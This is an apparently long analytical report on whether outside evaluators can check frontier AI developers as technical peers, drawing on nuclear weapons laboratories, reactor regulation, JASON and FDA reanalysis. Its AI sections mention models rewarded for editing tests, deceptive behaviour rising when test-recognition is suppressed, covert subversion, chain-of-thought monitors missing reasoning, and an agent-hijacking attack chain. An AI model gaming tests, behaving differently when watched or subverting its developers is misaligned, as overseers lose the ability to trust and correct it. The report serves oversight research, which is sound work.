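# Can outside evaluators be technical peers of frontier AI developers without training frontier models?

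## Who checks frontier AI models, and what being a technical peer means

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. These companies publish long safety documents. A system card is released with a model and describes the tests the company ran on it. In a risk report, the company argues that the danger from its models is at a stated level. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of one such danger from "very low" to "low", according to Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The danger was misalignment in high-stakes situations, which roughly means models acting against their makers' intentions where much depends on it.

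Anthropic has most of what a reader would need to dispute that "low". External evaluators try to narrow this gap. These government institutes, nonprofits and firms assess a developer's models or safety practices but do not train frontier models themselves. It is an open question whether they can check a developer's work as equals or only comment on what the developer decides to show them.

### How a developer makes a frontier model

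A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and an architecture, which specifies how a computer combines the weights with a piece of text. The output is a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next. The intermediate numbers in this calculation are called activations.

The developer first pretrains the model, starting from random weights. The training software runs an enormous amount of text through the model and checks how much probability it gave to each word that came next. It then calculates the gradient, which shows the direction in which a small change to each weight would have improved the prediction. The software makes these changes and moves on to more text. The pretrained model can continue almost any document, but it does not yet behave like an assistant. To get that behavior, the developer fine-tunes the model by training it further on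 a smaller, chosen collection of text, such as example conversations.

The next stage is reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts tasks, such as repairing a program, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A task together with its tools and grader is called an environment, and the full record of one attempt is called a rollout. In a 2025 system card, OpenAI describes its o-series models as products of large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers. This stage is important for safety because a flawed grader can reward cheating. If a model can pass a programming task by editing the tests, and the grader does not detect this, training makes the model more likely to edit tests. The environments and rollouts contain the evidence that this happened, but the finished model may show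 little trace of it.

Throughout training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights, and can compare them to find out when a behaviour first appeared. It then picks a version, adds safeguards such as classifiers (programs that scan traffic and block dangerous requests), and releases it. By then, the developer's staff have often used the model for some time.

The public sees only that last product. Outsiders normally lack the material that OpenAI announced in November 2026 it would open to four evaluators. As quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, this material consists of model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documentation, and conversations with the engineers who did the work. Developers guard some things even more closely. Anthropic gives one team of evaluators roughly the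 same access as its own risk staff but withholds its models' architecture, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Public disclosure about pretraining data is limited by comparison. The details in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* include that the company runs a web crawler and that website owners can opt out of it.

### The evaluators

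Andrew Freedman, head of the nonprofit Fathom, estimates in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. Seven of them are most relevant to this report.

- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a British government body that tests frontier models, often before release. In November 2024 it and its American counterpart completed their first joint evaluation, of an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, covering biology, hacking and software skills, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*.
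- The American counterpart, part of the Commerce Department, has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and in June 2025 became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with much the same duties, as FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* recounts. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*.
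- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do on their own and reviews developers' risk reports. METR states that it takes no payment for risk assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models.
- Apollo Research studies whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether anyone would notice.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research group, has agreed to examine OpenAI's own alignment tests for gaps, which makes it a checker of checks.
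- SecureBio is a biosecurity nonprofit. Its virology test is one of the three public benchmarks that developers use most often to judge biological risk, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*.
- Goodfire is a company that specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. In its work at OpenAI the main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, as ITPro reports, so in that role it looks more like a specialist contractor than an auditor.

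Some of these organisations now have staff, called embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with some of the access that employees have. These arrangements are a few weeks or months old and vary a lot.

### Four kinds of claim

The claim "our models are safe enough" is too broad to check all at once. It depends on smaller claims, which fall into four kinds according to where their evidence is found.

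Some claims concern what the model can do, or what it does under test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that the model is "not more capable overall" than Claude Fable 5, the most capable model Anthropic had on general release. The comparison matters to the safety argument because the company had already judged the alignment risk from Fable 5 to be very low, and it can rely on that judgement for a model that is no more capable and shows no worrying new tendencies. Anyone with good access to both models can run their own tests of the comparison.

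Other claims concern what happens inside the model. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, Anthropic's researchers located the internal activity that corresponds to the model recognising a test, and suppressed it. Deceptive behaviour then rose by more than it had in earlier models, according to a summary of the system card by the website All Things How. This suggests that some of the model's good behaviour in ordinary tests depends on recognising them as tests. Repeating the experiment requires access to the model's internals, which a chat window doesn't provide.

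Another kind of claim is about how the company trained the model. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview has a chapter on training monitoring. It covers the RL environments, the training data, an exercise in which people tried to defeat the RL monitoring, and the risk of contamination, and it ends with an overall conclusion about the training process. The finished model is weak evidence about such claims, because two quite different training histories could produce models that answer the same test in the same way.

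The remaining claims concern how the company monitors its employees' AI agents, how it protects the weights against theft, and whether safeguards run where it believes they do. In one case from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons were off for contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026, about 133 million chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Tests of the public product would not have revealed this, because the fault was in the company's internal systems.

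A single worry, such as subversion by a model, can involve all four kinds. The newsletter writer thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reproduces the claims about subversion that Apollo Research is to assess at OpenAI: that training did not reward it, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The last claim depends partly on whether the text a model writes reflects what it computes, which is a question about internals. An evaluator who can test only the finished model can assess only the second claim.

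### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines the three usual terms for an evaluator's level of access to a model. Black-box access lets an evaluator send queries and read the outputs, sometimes including the chain of thought. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as some activations or the log-probabilities, which indicate the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. White-box access is full access to the system, including activations, gradients and the ability to fine-tune the model.

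Each step changes what an evaluator can find out. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in ten thousand tries. An evaluator who can only sample outputs will need around ten thousand tries to see it once, while one with log-probabilities can calculate its probability directly. With white-box access, an evaluator can also train the model further to bring out abilities it does not show when asked, or repeat an experiment like the one on test recognition.

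The three terms leave a lot out, though. With black-box access, a developer may give evaluators a version that ordinary customers cannot get, one that never refuses and has the classifiers off. White-box access doesn't require possession of the weights, since a developer can run an evaluator's analyses through a controlled interface. Charnock and colleagues also treat information about the model and the time allowed for testing as separate from access to the model itself. They note that Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The distinction between information and access is most important for claims about training, because a person could have all of a model's weights and still not know which environments it was trained in.

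### What a technical peer can do

In this report, a technical peer is a reviewer who can reproduce a developer's result, reach their own result by another method, find evidence the developer did not offer, and show where a conclusion does not follow from the evidence. The term refers to competence to assess a claim and does not imply rank or a right to stop a release.

To reproduce a result, a reviewer needs the same model version, test and settings, and must know whether the developer tested a specially fine-tuned variant. Published reports often omit these details. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, so that readers can learn what a test contains, how the company ran it and how the result informed decisions. Reproducing a result exposes mistakes and exaggeration but not flaws in the test itself, because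 repeating a flawed test gives the same misleading result.

A second method is worth having because if two methods with different weaknesses agree, the result is stronger than one from either alone. OpenAI describes its external testing as open-ended work in which outside teams apply their own methods to reach an assessment. For GPT-5, this included METR's "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

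Evaluators who attack a system themselves can find evidence that the developer did not offer, as CAISI did in July 2025 with ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI had early access to the product and later attacked the released version. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the team found two new vulnerabilities and at first thought they were useless because other protections stood in the way. It then combined them with an attack that hijacks the AI agent itself, and the whole chain worked about half the time. A reviewer who works mainly from documents can ask good questions but is less likely to find something that nobody thought to mention. In METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic pilot risk report, for example, the non-public evidence consisted of existing internal materials, written answers and interviews with key employees, all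 from the company.

Showing that an inference is faulty requires the least access, and sometimes the published text is enough. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a June 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, raises three objections based on reading the card: monitoring the chain of thought misses reasoning that never reaches the text, the card underestimates how often the model recognises tests, and the AI graders come largely from the same family as the model they grade. The essay concludes only that some verdicts are more confident than the methods warrant. But outsiders can't show that an inference is faulty when its premises are secret. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"*, the evaluator METR's review of part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, notes that the report relies substantially on non-public evidence, some of which METR had seen only through other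 collaborations.

Pairing each of the four abilities with each of the four kinds of claim gives sixteen questions, and there is no reason to expect the same answer to all of them. A reviewer might be a full peer on what a model can do but only be able to criticise the company's argument about how it trained the model.

### The dispute

Some people argue that only those who build frontier models can judge them. Much of what an engineer learns from a large training run is never written down, such as which oddities are harmless, what shortcuts models tend to find, and how monitors fail in practice. Developers publish only part of what they know, so outsiders risk falling further behind with each generation of models. They also argue that the surest way to check a claim about training is to repeat the training with changes, which requires a frontier developer's computing resources. Rival nuclear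 weapons laboratories could check each other's work because each had its own computer codes, experiments and designers. AI evaluators have no equivalent, and on this view, working from an office inside the company would not give them one.

Others answer that access and expertise are enough, and that outsiders have mostly lacked the access. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* repeats an early statement about GPT-4 by ARC, the organisation from which METR grew, that a reliable judgement would require ARC to experiment on the final version of the model and fine-tune it themselves. Neither condition requires an evaluator to have built a model like GPT-4. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* lists Anthropic's own requirements for evaluators: expertise (including an understanding of how a model can undermine a test by faking good behaviour), independence, access that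 extends to training and safeguards, and freedom to publish. Experience of training a frontier model is not among them. Anthropic also compares the arrangement to bank supervision. It accepts the builders' premise that a large bank knows its own risks better than any outside observer, but draws the opposite conclusion, that examiners should work inside the bank.

The two sides are partly talking about different things. The builders' case depends on both knowledge that people carry in their heads and computers that only a few companies own. An evaluator can hire people with the knowledge, but loses some independence by doing so. Robin Bloomfield, a British safety specialist who has worked on both nuclear systems and AI evaluation, told NPR that evaluators with real expertise will probably have crossed paths with the people they assess. The hired experts' knowledge also becomes outdated after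 they leave the developer. The computers are harder to get, but how much that matters depends on the claim being checked, since testing a finished model takes far less computing than training another one.

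## How rival nuclear weapons laboratories checked each other

The best precedent for the view that evaluators must train frontier models to be peers is the pair of American laboratories that design nuclear warheads, Los Alamos in New Mexico and Lawrence Livermore in California. Each employs people who could have done the other's work. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015), a study ordered by Congress, defines peer review as review by people who are independent of the work but "could have carried out that activity". By that definition, the members of JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, are not peers of the weapon designers, because they may come from other fields.

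This is stricter than the standard for a technical peer, who needs to be able to check the work but not to do it. The history of the two laboratories gives some idea of whether the stricter standard is necessary.

### What made the laboratories peers

Los Alamos opened in 1943 and produced the first atomic bombs. The government opened Livermore in 1952 as a competitor, with a charter to pursue designs different from those at Los Alamos. Edward Teller and others thought Los Alamos was doing too little to develop a hydrogen bomb. Having a second group of designers also made it less likely that everyone would have the same blind spot. Livermore's first few designs failed in tests in 1953 and 1954. By 1955 its designs were starting to work, and it later developed its own technical culture, according to the National Academies.

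Both laboratories design the nuclear explosive package, the part of a warhead that produces the nuclear explosion. A third laboratory, Sandia, designs the non-nuclear parts, such as the radar and the system that arms and fires the weapon.

Los Alamos and Livermore each have their own designers and simulation codes, the programs that predict how a weapon will behave. The codes differ in their physics as well as their programming. In 2015 the two laboratories still used different equations of state for plutonium, which describe how the metal's pressure depends on its density and temperature. So an error in one laboratory's treatment of plutonium might not appear in the other's.

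During the Cold War, both laboratories could also compare their predictions with real explosions. The United States carried out 1,032 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992, by the National Academies' count, and some results differed strikingly from the best available predictions.

### A Cold War design competition

Los Alamos and Livermore held more than 50 formal competitions in this period. The military set the requirements. For the W88, a late Cold War warhead, the main challenge was to make the weapon smaller while still reliably reaching a set explosive yield.

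Two teams then worked separately, Los Alamos with Sandia's staff in Albuquerque and Livermore with a Sandia branch next door. Each team used its own codes and had colleagues review the design. Some competitions continued through engineering and fabrication to a prototype test, but this was too expensive to do every time. Production staff could tell the designers whether a design could be manufactured, and the nuclear test showed whether it worked. The team whose design was chosen often continued developing it, but the government occasionally gave that job to the other team to even out the workload. The National Academies report that both laboratories achieved notable reductions in size in the W88 competition.

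The government got an answer to the same question from each laboratory, and then a test result that neither could dispute. Neither laboratory had the job of approving the other's designs, and direct review between them was rarer and less formal than it is now, happening mainly after a test had failed. But a laboratory with overlapping expertise could also stop a rival's project. Livermore researchers developed a concept for an x-ray laser powered by a nuclear bomb and took it to preliminary testing, and Los Alamos showed that it was infeasible.

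### After explosive testing stopped

On 23 September 1992, Los Alamos carried out the last test before the American moratorium, according to Grant's *Bridging Divider* (2021). After that, designers had to infer how a whole weapon would perform from evidence about its parts.

The laboratories could still consult the records of old tests, inspect weapons from the stockpile for defects and ageing (known as surveillance), and run partial experiments. In a hydrodynamic test, high explosive crushes an inert substitute for the plutonium. Subcritical experiments use real nuclear material but stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. Scientists at either laboratory design these experiments and try to get close to real conditions because the less they have to extrapolate, the more they can trust the result, according to a magazine article from Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025).

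Designers build a simulation model, called a baseline, that reproduces a weapon's test history. They use it to predict how the weapon would behave in conditions that nobody tested, such as when a part has aged for forty years. Two models can both fit the test history and still predict different behavior for the aged part. Paul Peercy, who co-chaired the National Academies study, said in the House Armed Services Committee's *National Academies Study on Peer Review and Design Competition* (2016) that the two laboratories' models do give different answers.

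The laboratories express their confidence as a ratio, M/U, where M is the margin by which a critical stage of the weapon exceeds the minimum it needs to work and U is the uncertainty in that margin. As an invented example, suppose a stage fails below 10 units of energy and one laboratory's code predicts 13, give or take 1. The margin is 3 and the uncertainty is 1, so the ratio is 3, which looks comfortable. If the rival's code fits the same old tests but predicts 10.5, the margin may be only 0.5, and the first laboratory must either explain why the other code is wrong or increase its uncertainty. A laboratory with a single code estimates U by varying its own assumptions, so it can easily miss an error that all its runs share.

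### A review under the Independent Nuclear Weapon Assessment Process

The first big review after the moratorium took place in 1996 and 1997. Two complete teams, one from each design laboratory with its Sandia partners, separately assessed the W76 warhead. The laboratories later moved to smaller reviews that they found less cumbersome. One is the Independent Nuclear Weapon Assessment Process (INWAP), which the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore started in 2008 with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that oversees the laboratories.

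*The Annual Assessment Reporting Process* (Shalles, 2020) describes how four teams from Livermore each assess one of four Los Alamos weapons: the B61 bomb and the W76, W78 and W88 warheads.

The U.S. Code's *Annual assessments and reports to the President and Congress* gives the teams access to all surveillance and underground test data for every weapon in the stockpile, including weapons they are not reviewing. It also requires them to run independent calculations and pursue independent experiments, but it lets the NNSA decide whether to set up such teams at all. Congress moved the provision to another title of the U.S. Code in 2025 and kept these terms.

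A Livermore team makes its own computational model of the Los Alamos weapon and uses its own tools to simulate how well the weapon would meet the military's requirements. The team gives a preliminary report in April to the Los Alamos staff who work on that weapon, reports to the deputy director for weapons in July, briefs the director in August, and issues its written report in December.

When the two laboratories get different results, they try to find out why. For example, they had disagreed for years about plutonium's equation of state. According to the National Academies, they resolved some of the disagreements and reduced the uncertainty in both laboratories' simulations by closely examining where each laboratory's approach fitted the data and where it did not. For the annual assessment, the director hears the Livermore team's findings and the Los Alamos designers' response. A red team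 with members from all three laboratories also challenges the assessment.

The director then decides what to conclude. By 30 September he or she signs a letter to the secretaries of energy and defence, which later goes to the president and Congress. In it, the director must summarise what the red team and the Livermore teams found and say whether the country needs a nuclear test to settle any problem. So Livermore cannot overrule Los Alamos, but the director cannot leave out Livermore's findings. However, the director writes the summary, and it is due before Livermore's written reports.

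INWAP gives reviewers everything they need to be technical peers. They have a baseline that reproduces the known results, separate codes that provide a second method, independent experiments that can reveal evidence the other laboratory did not offer, and enough knowledge to challenge an inference. Current and former directors told the National Academies' committee that having no winners or losers also helps. No funding depends on the outcome, so the designers have less reason to be defensive.

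### The 2015 National Academies study

The study's committee had 14 members, all with security clearances, and visited the three laboratories. Its main finding about peer review was favourable. Each laboratory took part in roughly 800 weapons-related reviews a year, about half of them internal. The committee credited Cold War competitions and INWAP with showing the value of "independent teams, using different approaches and methods". It recommended that Los Alamos and Livermore keep independent design capabilities so that they could continue reviewing each other. It also reported concerns that staff were moving between the laboratories and that pressure to share codes would make the laboratories too alike.

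The evidence for this favourable finding is weaker than one might expect. The National Academies concede that there are few examples of peer review leading to a major change of course. The committee offers a plausible explanation, which is that the designers are usually right and find many mistakes themselves while preparing for a review. It also looked for cases in which peer review had missed a problem and found no clear ones. That offers little reassurance, because the laboratories chose the speakers, and without explosive tests a flaw that both laboratories missed could stay hidden for decades.

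The committee was much more worried about design. The laboratories had not held a full competition since 1992. Later exercises had involved only paper studies and simulations, and the staff with hands-on experience of designing or testing a weapon would all be gone in "the next decade or so". Ten years later, the National Institute for Public Policy (2025) wrote that critical skills had atrophied and that the laboratories would need prototype or new warhead programmes to train a new generation.

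As a remedy, the committee proposed competitions, perhaps one every five years, in which the laboratories would design, engineer and build a complete nuclear device and test it without a nuclear explosion. The device would never enter the stockpile. A few dozen staff would take part, with more in the first year. The committee thought the extra cost would be modest because the laboratories were already paying for similar research.

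At the House Armed Services Committee hearing, Jill Dahlburg, the other co-chair, compared design to cooking. She said a beginner with only a recipe or a video will probably do worse than one who has stood in the kitchen and seen what the cook means by a pinch of salt. She added that, as a scientist, you "can delude yourself very easily" if you never compare your work with experiment.

Some of the study's own reviewers did not fully support its conclusions. In *Comments on Peer Review and Design Competition*, the physicist Schwitters (2016) strongly endorsed independent design capabilities for the sake of peer review but called the prototype plan too vague to analyse. He asked why the exercise should cover only design, and how anyone would choose a winner. Ambrose (2016) reports in *Physicists Present Divergent Views on Need for Nuclear Weapon Design Competitions* that Richard Garwin, who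 helped design the first hydrogen bomb, accepted that competitions can refresh skills but pointed to work on nonproliferation and counter-terrorism as another way to exercise them.

The most recent attempt at a competition had also gone badly. In the Reliable Replacement Warhead study, each team criticised the other's design at a large meeting in front of officials. The criticism improved both designs but left resentment that remained in 2015. Congress cancelled the programme in 2008, before either team had built a prototype, according to Physics Today's *Academies urge new weapons designs* (2015).

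### Does judging require building?

The weapons laboratories are the strongest historical case that technical peers need experience building the kind of system they review. The reviewers whom both laboratories trusted were designers, and the committee linked good review to keeping two groups of people who could design a weapon. Designers learned where their codes were weak from tests that contradicted their predictions, and it is hard to see how anyone could learn this as well from reading a code's manual.

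But the study's own findings don't fit the argument very well. The committee judged peer review to be "healthy and robust" 23 years after the last full competition, but found that design competition was not. If good review depended directly on recent building, the two should have declined together. A defender can answer that veterans of the testing era were still on staff in 2015 and that younger reviewers relied on their experience. I think that is fair, and that reviews done after the last veterans had retired would be a better test.

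A Livermore team assessed the W76 without having designed it. In 2001 the government also made Livermore responsible for refurbishing the nuclear package of the W80, a Los Alamos design. Livermore's staff had to study the warhead thoroughly before they could change it, and Los Alamos then reviewed their work. Experts can evidently understand a weapon they did not design by studying its records, at least if they have worked on similar ones.

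The proposed competitions also would not have restored the feedback that had surprised designers most, which came from nuclear explosions. A prototype shows whether a factory can make a design, but without a nuclear explosion it can't show whether the design would perform as the code predicts. Jim Cooper, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, asked the co-chairs, "How do you make it real without it being real?" The committee also wanted design skills for reasons that have little to do with review, such as meeting new military threats and understanding foreign weapons.

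On this evidence, the laboratories checked each other after 1992 mainly by using separate codes and shared data. Building weapons had contributed earlier and less directly, by producing the test data and by repeatedly making designers commit to a prediction and then see the result. Someone who never builds could get some of that practice by predicting the outcomes of other people's experiments, provided those people share the results. For an AI evaluator, this might mean forecasting the effect of a change in a training run before the developer reveals the result.

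The history of the weapons laboratories cannot settle whether reviewers need to have built weapons to judge them well, because weapons builders did nearly all the reviewing. There was no group of equally well-informed reviewers who had never built a weapon to compare them with. Reactor regulators, by contrast, have typically never built a reactor.

### Sandia, the laboratory without a twin

Sandia is closer to the position of an AI developer whose outside reviewers lack the backing of a comparable organisation, because no other American laboratory covers the full range of its work on non-nuclear parts. Sandia can test most of what it makes, which is a big advantage over the design laboratories.

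During the Cold War, Sandia had some internal independence because it was split between Albuquerque and Livermore. The Livermore branch, which opened in 1956, took on the culture of the neighbouring Lawrence Livermore laboratory and prided itself on designing systems differently from Albuquerque. Both branches relied on the same groups in Albuquerque for components such as radars and neutron generators, so they were not fully separate. The two sites now share a single distributed programme.

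Sandia also has an internal assessment team that reports to the laboratory's director and is separate from the groups it reviews. Its technical experts all come from Sandia and serve for up to three years. The National Academies describe a case that shows the weakness of relying on insiders. Sandia's in-house reviewers missed a mathematical error in the safety design of an arming and firing system. Someone from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment found the error, despite not having worked on weapons systems. The US Air Force then made changes to reduce the problem.

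The committee recommended that Sandia create internal competition. For high-priority problems, independent teams should use different approaches to produce competing designs, and reviewers should then examine the components and the full system. It also told Sandia to use more outside experts, because people close to a technology can miss its subtle weaknesses. Internal teams can supply a second method when no other organisation has the equipment, but they are less good at questioning what everyone at the laboratory believes, and they all answer to the same management.

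### Where the comparison breaks down

One government owned both design laboratories and could order them to share. The law entitles Livermore's reviewers to Los Alamos's test data without having to negotiate for it. AI evaluators mostly depend on what a developer agrees to show them, and rival developers also test each other's models by agreement. Equivalent access for AI evaluators would include the training environments, rollouts and checkpoints for every recent model, and enough computing power to analyse them.

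Common ownership also has drawbacks. Cooper asked the co-chairs in writing whether review could suffer if the two laboratories had identical boards, and they replied that vigilant directors could prevent this. The government also has to pay for two of nearly everything. Mello (2014), a critic of the laboratories, called them substantially redundant and argued that peer review does not justify excessive duplication. Critics would make the same complaint about a second frontier AI developer kept running mainly to check the first.

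The weapons also change slowly. Livermore's teams can return to the same four Los Alamos weapons every year and improve their models of them, while an AI evaluator may have only days with a system that its developer will replace within months. But AI evaluators can run the finished system as often as their access and budget allow, which neither laboratory has been able to do with its weapons since 1992.

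## Reviewers who judge technology they do not build

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides whether companies may build and run reactors, but it has never built one. Applicants can't melt down a working reactor as a test, so they have to use calculations and smaller experiments to argue that their designs are safe. NRC reviewers read this argument and can redo important parts of it with their own computer codes, which the agency calls confirmatory analysis.

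### The reactor regulator's own codes

American reactor regulators were not always very independent. In the late 1960s the NRC's forerunner paid Westinghouse and General Electric to test the emergency cooling systems they had designed, according to Leyse's *NRC Cherry-Picking in the Post-Fukushima Era* (2018), which is critical of the agency.

NRC's *Independent Confirmatory Calculations* describes the agency's current family of computer codes. SCALE and PARCS calculate what the neutrons do, and from that how much power the reactor produces and how much heat the fuel gives off after shutdown. FAST calculates the condition of the fuel rods. TRACE uses this kind of information to calculate how water and steam carry heat away, for example after a pipe breaks. A reviewer can then check whether the metal around the fuel stays below the legal limit of 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit (about 1,200 degrees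 Celsius). For accidents in which the fuel melts, MELCOR estimates how much radioactive material would escape.

The NRC needs experimental data to check its codes, and it does not run all the experiments itself. For new types of fuel, it is getting data from fuel vendors and others. According to the NRC's *Computer Codes*, it also shares its cooling codes with partner countries, which test them and report errors.

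### Boron in the NuScale reactor

The review of a small reactor designed by NuScale shows what a reviewer can do with these methods. The reactor's cooling water contains boron, which absorbs neutrons and helps keep the chain reaction off after a shutdown. In an emergency, valves open, water boils in the core, and the steam condenses on cooler surfaces. Most of the boron stays behind, so the condensed water contains almost none. This water collects around and below the core, and if something then pushed it in, the chain reaction could restart.

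NuScale changed its reactor design in 2020 after the NRC's advisory committee of outside experts commented on a boron dilution problem. Shanlai Lu, an NRC reviewer, thought the changes were insufficient and refused to endorse parts of the approval. His *Evaluation of NuScale Post ECCS Actuation Boron Dilution Events* (2020) examines the company's assumptions.

One assumption was about how well the water in the core mixes with the boron-rich water above it. NRC staff treated the two as separate volumes and assumed that 95% of the water lost by boiling came back from above with its boron. In that calculation, the chain reaction restarted after about 20 hours, even with every control rod inserted. Another assumption, about how much boron leaves with the steam, relied on a formula NuScale had taken from German tests for a different type of reactor, with a flow almost 100 times higher. The formula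 gave values about half those in two other sets of measurements. When the staff tried other formulas, the chain reaction restarted within 72 hours.

Lu also asked what would happen if operators pumped in cold water after the emergency system had started. His preliminary answer, from hand calculations and computer runs, was that one such action could fill the core with diluted water in less than a minute. To estimate the risk, he combined the frequency of emergencies, the share of the fuel cycle with enough boron for dilution to matter, and the chance of an operator error. He put the frequency of core damage between one in 30,000 and one in 3 million a year.

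Some of his colleagues disagreed. The NRC official who answered him accepted that the water around the core would become diluted, but pointed out that NuScale had evaluated how diluted it would get over 72 hours and that the staff had reviewed the evaluation. In its report to the NRC, the advisory committee asked to see a recovery strategy that would prevent such accidents, and the NRC went on to certify the design.

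NuScale later applied for approval of a more powerful version. The NRC staff updated their calculations of what happens when operators pump in water and concluded that a restart would require an unlikely combination of a leak, a failed shutdown, failed emergency cooling, a long time for the boron to become diluted, and operators pumping faster than the specified rate for one pump. The agency approved this version in May 2025 (NRC, *Standard Design Approval for the NuScale Power Company, LLC US460 Power Plant*, 2025). The new version adds boron automatically when emergency cooling starts, without needing electrical power. Lu had suggested a similar device in 2020, although that doesn't prove his dissent was the reason for it.

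Lu's review involved most of what a technical peer does. He had NuScale's data and computer model, knew which published measurements to compare them with, and could show which conclusions depended on a doubtful assumption. But some of his runs, and some of the staff's later ones, used NuScale's model, so their results could contain its errors.

### JASON and the ageing of plutonium

The JASON scientists had less to work with than the NRC when they reviewed the two weapons laboratories. Their review concerned the pit, the plutonium shell that conventional explosives crush to start the first stage of a nuclear weapon. The Federation of American Scientists' *Jason Releases Summary of Long-awaited Plutonium Aging Report* explains that the second stage fails completely if the first releases too little energy. Plutonium's radioactivity slowly damages the pit, and how long pits last affects how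 soon the government needs to make new ones.

Los Alamos and Livermore had until September 2006 to estimate the lifetimes of the main types of pit, and Congress required JASON to review the work. The official announcement, quoted by Lewis (2006), described the reviewers as academics with experience in nuclear physics and the weapons programme. They attended briefings from July 2004 to June 2006, including separate sessions on the old nuclear test data and on the statistics. According to *Pit Lifetime* (Hemley, Meiron and colleagues, 2007), the questions that remained by the end were whether the laboratories had produced a scientifically valid lifetime for each weapon and where more work was needed.

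The laboratories had three kinds of evidence. They had results from past nuclear explosions that used pits of various ages. They had measured the properties of old plutonium and of plutonium they had aged artificially by adding an isotope that decays faster. They had also run simulations in which the metal's properties changed with age.

JASON could assess much of this using ordinary physics. For example, metals in nuclear reactors can swell because radiation damage opens small holes in them. Nobody had seen such holes in aged plutonium, but they might have needed more time to form. The panel pointed to a theoretical reason to think they would not form. In metals that swell, an extra atom squeezed into the crystal expands it by more than a missing atom shrinks it. In the plutonium alloy used in most pits, calculations give the opposite result, so radiation damage should not create the strain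 that holes relieve.

The panel also examined how the laboratories calculated a lifetime. A pit reaches the end of its life when its margin M falls to the level of the uncertainty U. If ageing is well understood and reduces the margin by an amount S each year, the lifetime is

T = (M₀ − U₀) / S

where M₀ and U₀ are the values for a new pit. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that the margin starts at 3, the uncertainty is 1, and the margin falls by 0.02 a year. The pit lasts 100 years. If the margin starts at only 1.2, the pit lasts 10 years, and a small increase in the uncertainty, from 1 to 1.1, cuts this to 5. JASON made the same point in general terms: for weapons with low margins, different ways of handling errors give different lifetimes. It therefore told the laboratories to concentrate on managing the margins.

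Hemley and colleagues concluded that most weapon types had credible minimum lifetimes for plutonium ageing of more than 100 years, and that there were clear remedies for the others. The laboratories' own public figure was at least 85 years for most pits.

JASON also asked for more work, most urgently further peer review of several lifetime estimates within weeks. The laboratories had largely completed that review by the time the report came out. JASON also wanted experiments on the strength of plutonium under conditions closer to those in an implosion, because the existing measurements came from metal deformed slowly at ordinary temperature and pressure. Finally, it asked for samples to be artificially aged to the equivalent of several centuries, so that the laboratories could interpolate between measurements instead of extrapolating beyond them.

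The panel had no power to make this happen. In a 2019 letter, which NNSA (2020) forwarded to Congress, JASON credited the laboratories with important progress on artificial ageing but found that they had given too little priority to ageing studies in general. It called their new research plan sensible but said a detailed assessment would require more information.

The 2006 conclusion has held up so far. According to JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026), some effects of ageing began to appear after 2010 in both stockpile-age and artificially aged plutonium, but the changes are gradual and do not cast doubt on the weapons' present performance. Liang's *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'* (2026) notes that the government published only the summary of this study.

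*Pit Lifetime* does not describe JASON developing its own code or running its own experiments. The panel could test the laboratories' reasoning and identify missing evidence, but it depended on the laboratories to produce that evidence.

### Reanalysis of drug trials

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell drugs that it neither invented nor tested. Companies give it their trial reports and the records of individual patients, which show what each patient took, what happened to them, and when any dropped out. FDA statisticians can rerun the company's main analysis, then vary it to see whether the drug's apparent benefit depends on the company's choices, such as its assumption about the patients who dropped out.

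The FDA can also use the records to question how a company has labelled events. In 2003 its reviewers noticed that GlaxoSmithKline had used the label "emotional lability" for some possible suicidal behaviour by children taking the antidepressant paroxetine. The FDA then requested data from the makers of other antidepressants. Experts at Columbia University reclassified the events without knowing which patients had taken a placebo. The combined data covered 24 trials and more than 4,400 children and adolescents. About 4% of those on a drug had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% of those on a placebo, though no one in the trials died by suicide. In 2004 the FDA ordered its strongest type of warning for these drugs.

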